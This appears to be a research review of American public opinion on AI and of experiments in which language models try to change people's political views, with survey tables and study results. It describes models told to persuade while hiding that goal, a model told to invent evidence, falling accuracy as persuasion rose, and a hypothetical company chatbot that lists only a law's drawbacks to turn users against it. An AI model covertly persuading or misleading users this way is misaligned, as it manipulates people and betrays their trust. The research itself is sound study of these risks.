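Survey results are much less consistent on what should be done about AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that wants limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on its development until developers prove it safe. A year later Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Only 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down.

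More than half of the apparent support for a pause had gone. Concern about AI did not fall in the year between, so the list of options probably explains most of the difference. People who simply want AI companies to be more careful could say yes to a pause when no alternative is mentioned, then pick "slow down" when it is listed. Their general view is the same both times, but they have no settled view of a pause.

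The Future of Life Institute's own survey contains a similar sign. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and almost two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both. The two positions are compatible if the slow development comes after the pause, but campaigners for either one could count the same people as supporters.

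In its June 2026 survey, Pew asked 3,488 people about both AI in general and particular uses of it. Just over half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Yet Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that respondents were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks as long as a human checked the work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. When Pew asked about healthcare tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable, and large shares were unsure what effect AI would have.

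People are less likely to take a side when a situation is less familiar. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes seven scenarios in which someone learns that AI played a part in something, such as a politician's speech or a painting. Reactions leaned negative in all seven, but many people expressed no opinion either way.

A bill also has to settle details that Quinnipiac's question about guardrails left out, such as who would inspect the models, how dangerous a model would have to be, and what a company would pay for breaking the rules. A company that opposes the bill can agree with the 91% who want guardrails and argue only that these ones are badly designed, and few people have any opinion on those details. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did mention one drawback, slower development, and support held up well, but respondents did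 not hear an opponent describe the other drawbacks.

People can hold definite views on a particular proposal if they can picture it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community, a finding that local ballots tested in November 2026. The poll fits Converse's finding about policies that affect a visible group, since a data center affects the people who live near it.

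### What people know and what they think they know

Surveys often ask people how well they understand AI, but the answers are hard to interpret because using a chatbot makes people feel knowledgeable. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* that AI use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The respondents were online volunteers, so the result may not hold for the whole population.

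If she is right, a quiz and a question about certainty will identify different people as having weak opinions. A daily AI user who scores badly on the quiz may feel quite sure of his views, and on the Bayesian account he should then be harder to persuade than you would expect from his score. A cautious reader of technology news might score well and still be open to argument.

Familiarity does not reliably make people warm to AI. According to CBS News, younger Americans are more likely than older ones to say they use AI and understand it well. But adults under 30 have grown more worried, and in June 2026, 55% told Pew they were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority had said so. This makes it less likely that people worry about AI only because it is unfamiliar and will worry less as they use it.

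### Where AI ranks among the country's problems

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories. There is no category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology". In September 2026, 1% of people gave an answer in that category, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, while 13% named the cost of living and 11% named the economy in general.

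On this measure, salience did not rise during 2026. Gallup (2026) recorded at most 1% for technology between November 2025 and May 2026, and the figure was no higher in September. By then, warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news, and nearly three-quarters of the public expressed some concern about human survival.

The midterm elections in November brought the same result from several directions:

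- In the AP's survey of voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten the state of democracy. All other issues together had to share what was left.
- The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.
- Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% of voters gave.

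In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of senior congressional staffers listed inflation among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 6% listed AI or data centers.

These questions are only rough measures of concern, however. Gallup's records only what people name as the most important problem, so Ruth could move AI from tenth place on her list to second without affecting the result. In a typical sample of about 1,000 people, 1% is ten people, too few for a small rise to stand out. People may also express worries about AI in answers that don't mention it. A truck driver in Minnesota told the AP that his main concern about AI was losing his job, and if Gallup called him he might well say "unemployment". *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers worried that technology could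 make their jobs obsolete rose 7 points in a year, to 27%.

The evidence therefore shows that AI had not become a leading issue by the end of 2026, though it could have climbed from the bottom of people's lists to the middle. Some forecasters expect it to climb further. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 96 forecasters answering *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* predicted that 11.7% of Americans will name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028, close to the 13% who named the cost of living in September 2026.

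### Whether party supporters are dividing

The partisan gap in Americans' concern about AI has reversed since 2023. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with the two parties at 50% and 51% in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, Democrats were at 56% and Republicans at 49%.

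Seven points is a modest gap, but other questions produce very different gaps. The widest gap in the table below comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and the next widest comes from an NBC News poll of registered voters that Smith (2026) described in *Poll*. The figures on pessimism are from YouGov (2026).

| Answer (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
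|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Negative feelings about AI (NBC News, March) | 56% | 33% | 23 |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society (YouGov, May) | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Negative view of AI (Annenberg, February–March) | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, June) | 71% | 66% | 5 |

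Republicans and Democrats disagree about how bad AI is, but much less about whether it is moving too fast. Two-thirds of Republicans say it is, even though President Trump has argued against slowing down, so they either have not heard his position or have not accepted it. Independents were less likely than supporters of either party to say AI is moving too fast, at 59%. They also tend to follow politics less, so the difference may be due more to attention than to ideology.

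Most people have not yet connected AI with a party. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and AP-NORC found that few people thought either party had an advantage in handling it. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll that asked voters which party they trusted more on AI. A small lead is compatible with most voters having no strong preference. Freeder and colleagues found stable opinions mainly among people who knew where the parties stood, and the parties have so far taken few clear positions on AI.

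Some of the apparent division may also be about the government rather than AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) reports that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. People commonly trust the government more when their own side runs it, and Republicans had held the presidency for a year. The Washington Times (2026) also links a partisan split over AI companies, absent in 2024, to the new administration's enthusiasm for AI. If the change of administration caused the gap, another change could shrink it or reverse it again.

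### Outside the United States

Most of the detailed evidence is American, and other publics do not necessarily share American attitudes. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares agreement with eight statements about AI, including both excitement and nervousness, across more than 30 countries. In 2025, people in Indonesia and China were very optimistic, while Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement across the statements. This could mean that the Japanese public has few opinions about AI, or that it dislikes agreeing strongly with survey statements.

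Between 2024 and 2025, several measures of opinion on AI rose sharply in Indonesia, while trust and excitement fell noticeably in some other countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found both concern and excitement across 37 countries, and pessimism about jobs and inequality.

AI seems to have similarly low salience abroad. In 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) lists the leading answers. In the median country, 23% named the economy, more than twice the share that named work, politics or safety, the next most common answers. AI was not among the leading answers.

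### Is opinion hardening?

The news in 2026 was a rough test of how firmly Americans hold their views on AI. In March, 55% of people told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good. Six months later, after news that included the warnings about rogue agents, the figures were 53% and 34%. Together with Pew's flat trend since 2023, this is the best evidence that general opinion has settled. YouGov described concern as rising quickly in September, so opinion may still be growing more negative on some questions, but no poll here shows it becoming more positive.

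Strong feelings about AI are also mostly negative. In the Annenberg survey, 22% felt very negative about AI and 7% very positive. In an October Ipsos poll that Roser cites, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Extreme views are often, but not always, firmly held. If these are, it will be easier to deepen the public's worry than to remove it.

The weak point in this argument is that a steady total can hide a lot of individual change. Suppose 52% of people are concerned this year and 52% next year. Perhaps nobody changed their mind. But if everyone answered at random, with a 52% chance of saying "concerned" each time, the totals would be about the same and about half of respondents would have switched answers.

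In the Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, which hints at such movement. During roughly the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more excited than concerned went from 10% to 9%. Many people may have changed their views in opposite directions, leaving the overall share almost the same. They may also have moved too little to change their answers, or misremembered their old opinions.

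To separate these possibilities, researchers have to interview the same people more than once, as in the Michigan study that Converse used. The trends above can't separate them because they compare totals for whole groups. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos all draw on standing panels, so they could ask the same people the same question about AI a few months apart and count how many change sides.

For now, the evidence that opinion is weakly held is strongest on AI policy, while general feelings about AI show the clearest signs of hardening. A company would probably struggle to make Americans feel good about AI, but it may not need to, because most decisions about regulation concern particular bills. Support for a bill can halve when a milder option appears, and half the public sides with neither party on such bills. These opinions could harden quickly if Democratic and Republican leaders took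 opposite sides on one well-known AI bill. Voters would then have the kind of simple link between party and policy that Converse described, and would be much harder to persuade.

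## Experiments in which AI systems try to change political opinions

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers ran more than 100,000 conversations in which an AI system tried to change someone's mind about politics. Most were about subjects like healthcare, immigration and presidential candidates. The results provide a baseline for judging whether opinions on AI are easier to change than opinions on ordinary political questions.

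### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the three largest experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some took part more than once, so the 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people.

Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 and then chatted with one of 19 LLMs. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to argue for the statement without revealing this goal. In the control group, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and phones. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

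These conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average. Much of the effect seems to come from the written argument rather than the back-and-forth. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people only about 3 points more than the message did.

The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions. The table includes some "open" models, which anyone can download and modify.

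| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (possibly zero) |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for companies' own models | 0.6 |
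| An instruction to argue from facts, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. This difference changed the model's persuasive effect by slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from 100 times more computation. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. But a developer can evidently change how persuasive its chatbot is in a routine update, and outsiders would have to run an experiment to detect the change.

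People outside the big companies can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This made a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was an adapted GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that someone with only a small open model could do the same.

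Personal information about participants did little to make the models more persuasive. Some models received the participant's own explanation of their view, and in the later experiments they could also receive the participant's age, party, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and rating of the issue's importance. No method of using this information added more than 1 point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found no significant difference between generic messages and messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had also found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

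A chatbot could therefore give every user the same case against a law and lose almost none of its persuasiveness. But the models in these experiments worked from a short questionnaire. The experiments did not test a chatbot that remembers years of a user's conversations, which would have much more information about that user.

### More claims and less accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they used the most facts. Models told to lead with evidence the participant probably hadn't heard moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, two techniques that human campaigners use, both did worse than this basic instruction.

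Many of the claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to be lower in the conditions that persuaded best. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The update that made GPT-4o much more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points.

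However, falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, a Llama model was told to invent evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. Its accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and it was no more persuasive. The small drop makes this a weak test, but across all conditions, having more false claims among a given total number of claims also did not increase persuasion. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

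Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. With this combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

### Choosing between candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried to change people's preferences between candidates in national elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

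The conversations moved support by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that this is more than the average political advertisement achieves. The effect is much smaller than the 9.4-point average in the British experiments on policy issues. People who opposed the candidate the AI supported moved the most. The AI was more persuasive when it talked about policies than about personality.

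Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where the effects were larger. They also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to an AI that supported that candidate than after talking to one that supported the rival.

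| Election | Difference for one candidate | Difference for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris, 3.1 | Trump, 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two AI systems arguing for opposing candidates, so the effect of each one was smaller. After a conversation with an AI that supported Harris, the share of people choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points. The equivalent rise for Carney was 5.0 points.

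The effects may be smallest in the United States because voters there had already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris. The idea of pretreatment predicts this pattern, but the countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for it.

In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on the right, although it had been told to stay factual. A model can thus give one side less accurate information without being told to.

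### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots and advertisements in a single experiment. Such comparisons usually take the two persuasive effects from different studies, with different participants and questions. In August 2025, they assigned Americans to watch a 30–60 second video, chat with an AI, or watch something unrelated to politics. The video and the AI both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state residents pay.

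The AI raised support for this policy by 20.3 percentage points, while the video raised it by 13.5. The AI also argued against raising the federal minimum wage and increased opposition by 13.6 points. The minimum wage video failed to display, so the researchers used an earlier study of similar people to estimate that it would have increased opposition by 5.9 points.

These percentages are not comparable with the 9.4 points in Britain. Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted how many people ended up on the AI's side, so a small movement away from the middle could count as a conversion. People also spent far more time with the AI, which wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, than with the video, which lasted a minute at most. A campaign that could buy several minutes of a voter's attention might narrow the gap between video and AI by using a longer video.

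In November 2025 the researchers tested newer models, which always argued against the participant's view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. Almost none of the models refused to take part. In one conversation, Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing for the one it was told to support.

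### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

A video is fairly easy for an AI to out-persuade because it can't respond to what the viewer thinks. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, who could respond. The study included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 British participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

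The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten policy issues the experiment would use. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

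| Persuader | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The list of issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations each | 7.2 |
| 56 debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
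| AI | An instruction to argue from facts | 13–14 |

None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI. The AI's lead over humans was slightly larger among participants who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points for those at the lower quartile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the upper quartile. AI also beat the canvassers at raising small donations to charity.

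The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore held some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' speed and length. This reduced the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and the estimated difference between them and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

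The tie explains the AI's advantage but doesn't remove it, because users of ordinary chatbots still get the fast, long replies. It also suggests that AI might have a smaller advantage in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second or two, but these experiments used only text.

### Why the number of claims matters

Both sets of British experiments suggest that AI persuades by quickly supplying many relevant claims. In the 2025 experiments, instructions that led a model to make more claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the gap between humans and AI was no longer statistically significant.

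Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. Slowing the AI cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, whereas losing 25 claims at 0.3 points each would have reduced it by 7.5. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 2.6 points. At that rate, coaching should have increased the debaters' effect by about 1.6 points, and their actual gain of 1.0 is close enough to be consistent with this.

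The slowed AI differed from the fast one in speed, length and number of claims all at once, so that test alone can't show which one mattered. Other results help to narrow it down:

- **Length.** When the researchers compared the number of claims with the number of words, claims predicted persuasion better.
- **Warmth.** Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.
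- **Storytelling and listening.** Human persuaders who said they relied on these more than on facts were no more persuasive than the others.
- **Confident language.** The AI used fewer words like "absolutely" and "definitely" than the humans did.
- **Less time to object.** Fast replies might persuade people by leaving them no time to think of counterarguments. Opinions formed that way should fade faster, but the AI's effects lasted at least as well as the humans' did.

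Election experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI is less persuasive when it avoids facts and evidence. In Canada, the share of people choosing Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a normal conversation in which the AI argued for him, but by only 2.5 points when the AI was told to avoid facts and evidence. Lin and colleagues found no such difference in vote choice for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

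Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence against a simple version of the explanation. They gave their models the same instruction that had worked so well in Britain, to argue from facts, but on average it made no difference. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change opinions more. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot suggested concrete action, such as calling a representative, but a chatbot may make such suggestions mainly to people it has already persuaded.

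The two findings are compatible if GPT-5 already made many claims without being told to, and the instruction only made its writing drier. Chen and colleagues rated the use of sources and numbers instead of counting claims, so their results don't show whether this happened. They do show that telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

Even if the number of claims is what matters, nobody knows why. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities. Each claim might add a little weight, as in the Bayesian calculation. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a mental shortcut of the kind Petty and Cacioppo described.

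Participants were bad at judging whether the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

True claims worked about as well as false ones, which may matter even more for AI policy. A company that wanted to turn users against a law could have its chatbot list a dozen accurate drawbacks and leave out the benefits, as the chatbot that advised Ruth did, and a fact-checker would find no errors.

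### How fast the effects fade

Three of these studies questioned participants again later. Vargiu and Nai found that about a third of the effect on Americans' preference between Harris and Trump remained after a month. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants who had talked to an AI or a human persuader 5 to 10 months earlier. Of those who had discussed policy issues, 2,782 answered again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

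If people lost 60% of the remaining shift in opinion every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. Around 14% of the shift produced by AI actually remained, so most of the change seems to disappear early, while a small part lasts much longer. This comparison is rough because it combines different studies and models, and the researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance.

The remaining 1.9 points are still evidence that some of the change was real. Participants sometimes tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, but would have little reason to keep doing so most of a year later. But a campaign that wanted to influence a vote would have to reach people shortly beforehand or keep talking to them, which a chatbot that people use every day could do more easily than a canvasser. Nobody in these experiments talked with an AI repeatedly about the same issue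 over months, so it is unknown whether the effects would add up.

### What a paid conversation leaves out

The people in these experiments agreed to discuss politics and were paid for it. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Most people would probably not spend that long discussing planning law or income tax with a chatbot in their free time. The experiments therefore measure how much such a conversation changes people's opinions, but not how many people would choose to have one.

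Participants on websites like Prolific may also differ from the general public. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their 2025 results to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. But people who sign up for surveys may still be more willing than others to read long messages.

The models also had instructions to persuade, whereas everyday chatbots mostly answer questions. A single slanted answer from an everyday chatbot would probably contain fewer claims about AI regulation and, if the explanation above is right, have a smaller effect.

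Finally, each person in the election experiments heard from only one side's AI. In a real campaign, if both sides had equally good chatbots, much of the change in opinion might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would then have a different kind of power, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for. AI companies have an obvious reason to favour one side on AI regulation, which they don't have on most issues.

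The issues in the 2025 British experiments included AI. The researchers divided politics into 15 areas, and "AI regulation and ethics" was one of six topics under technology. GPT-4o wrote four statements on each topic, two leaning left and two leaning right, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones. An earlier list of ten statements included one about letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. Chen and colleagues covered only immigration and the minimum wage.

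The main British results combine all the issues, so they don't include a separate effect for AI regulation. If the researchers kept all four statements and participants were spread evenly across the list, about 400 people in the treatment groups and 30 in the control groups discussed AI regulation. That would probably be enough to detect the usual effect of 9 points, but far too few to tell whether opinions on AI regulation moved 2 or 3 points more than opinions on other issues.

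## Whether weakly held opinions move further

Most theories of opinion formation predict that a persuader will move weak opinions further than firm ones. The experiments with AI persuaders that come closest to testing this give mixed results. They mostly compare different topics, or people who differ in traits such as interest in politics, but the prediction is about people who hold the same opinion more or less firmly.

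### Debates on thirty topics

Before the experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 60 US residents how much they agreed with propositions such as requiring students to wear school uniforms. They kept 30 of these and divided them into three groups of ten by strength of opinion, measured by how far people's answers lay from neutral.

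In the experiment, 900 Americans each debated one topic for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Each person argued a randomly assigned side. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

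When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people, which would raise an even chance to 64%. GPT-4 kept a clear advantage on low- and medium-strength topics. On high-strength topics, its estimated advantage was 64.2%, but the 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from −14.7% to +216.1%. That range includes zero, so the result was not statistically significant.

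The interval for topics on which opinions were firm also includes 81%, the average for all topics, and values far above it, so the AI may have kept its advantage on those topics. Salvi and colleagues analysed each group of topics separately, which shows whether the AI's advantage in that group differs from zero but not whether it differs between groups.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the estimate for low-strength topics was +120% and as imprecise as the one for high-strength topics. It would be significant, with an interval from about +14% to +323%. The advantage on low-strength topics would then be 1.34 times the advantage on high-strength topics, measured as a ratio of odds, with an interval from 0.53 to 3.38, where 1 means no difference. There would be very little evidence of a difference between the two results, even though only the low-strength one was significant.

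In the same study, for example, GPT-4 with personal details was significantly more persuasive than human debaters, while GPT-4 without them was not. The original paper also reported a significant difference between the two versions of GPT-4 (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes an error in that calculation, giving P = 0.07 and an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The study therefore does not establish that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. In the large British experiments, personal details added less than a point.

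Salvi and colleagues' preregistered analysis excluded the human debaters who had personal details about their opponents. In it, GPT-4 with such details had a significant advantage in all three topic groups, including the high-strength one.

Even a clear difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, because the researchers classified opinions as strong or weak by topic rather than by person. A head teacher may have firm views on school uniforms although most people don't. The researchers also asked participants how much they had thought about their topic before, which is closer to a personal measure, but they formed the groups from the earlier ratings.

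The results also measure GPT-4's lead over human debaters, so a smaller lead on high-strength topics could mean that the humans argued better there, even if the AI moved people just as far. Participants had to argue an assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, the debates tended to push them towards that side. Chatbot users don't have to argue an assigned side, so the results may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

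### Psychedelics and presidential candidates

Lin and colleagues provide a more striking contrast. In addition to their experiments on candidates, they ran one on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. About 500 people rated their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), and their rating determined which AI systems they might talk to.

| Starting position | Comparison | People | Effect in points | 95% interval |
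|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | AI arguing for yes, against a control conversation | 99 | 14.8 towards yes | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| 20 to 80 | AI arguing for yes, against AI arguing for no | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Above 80 | AI arguing for no, against a control conversation | 209 | 5.6 towards no | 2.3 to 8.9 |

In the US presidential experiment, people who talked to the pro-Trump AI and people who talked to the pro-Harris AI differed by 2.9 points in their preference between the candidates. If opposing AIs are equally persuasive, each one moved American voters' preference by about 1.5 points and the middle group in Massachusetts by about 11.

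Most people had probably not thought much about psychedelics policy, while nearly everyone had an opinion of Donald Trump. So the gap is what you would expect if weakly held opinions move further, but the two experiments also differ in several other ways.

One explanation for the gap is that candidates belong to parties. A voter who hears a good argument for the other side's candidate can still fall back on party loyalty, but there was no obvious party line on psychedelics. Party labels can't explain the whole gap, though, because AIs arguing for Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada produced a difference of 10.0 points, and both men led major parties.

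The kind of question probably matters more. A preference between candidates combines judgements about the economy, immigration, character and much else, so an argument about one of these changes only part of it, whereas a ballot measure concerns a single policy. In the British experiments, conversations about hundreds of policies moved people by 9.4 points on average, close to the 11 points for the psychedelics measure in Massachusetts. The comparison is rough because the models, instructions and participants differed, but it suggests opinions on psychedelics moved about as far as opinions on policy usually do.

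The presidential experiment also had each participant choose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and the AI argued about that. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee pointed out that people may have especially strong opinions on their top issues. They suggested considering randomly assigned issues instead, including some on which people lack strong opinions. That would have allowed a comparison of weak and strong opinions within one election.

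Even with the small sample, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the interval for the middle group starts at 17 points, far above 2.9. But the 500 participants discussed only one ballot measure, on psychedelics, and another obscure proposal might have moved people by 3 points or by 30.

The results within Massachusetts don't support the idea that weakly held opinions move further. People with extreme answers often hold them firmly, yet the strongest opponents moved 14.8 points, if anything more than the middle group. The strongest supporters moved only 5.6 points. The 9.3-point difference between opponents and supporters is itself uncertain, with an interval from roughly 0 to 19. Extreme answers also aren't always firmly held. Someone who had never heard of the measure might have picked 0 because legalising drugs sounded dangerous, then changed her mind when the AI described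 medical uses.

Answers to related questions suggest that participants actually reconsidered the subject. In the middle group, the two AIs produced a difference of 16.1 points on legalising psychedelics in general and 8.9 points on legalising drugs. The difference on cannabis was 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and there was no difference on whether drug legalisation is a matter for the states or the federal government. If participants had picked higher or lower numbers to please the researchers, the effect would probably not have shrunk so steadily as the questions moved away from psychedelics.

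### Interest, trust and familiarity

If weak opinions move further, people who follow politics less should usually be easier to persuade. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,523 Americans. Participants said whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On some topics they first talked to an LLM for three minutes. Some models had hidden instructions to argue for one side, while others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

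Models instructed to argue a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further than models that behaved naturally, which had no detectable effect.

The researchers had also registered five traits that might make people more or less persuadable: trust in LLMs, familiarity with them, belief that they are neutral, interest in politics, and the breadth of news a person follows. They tested whether the effect changed with each trait, a test missing from the debate experiment's comparison of topics. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the five made a significant difference.

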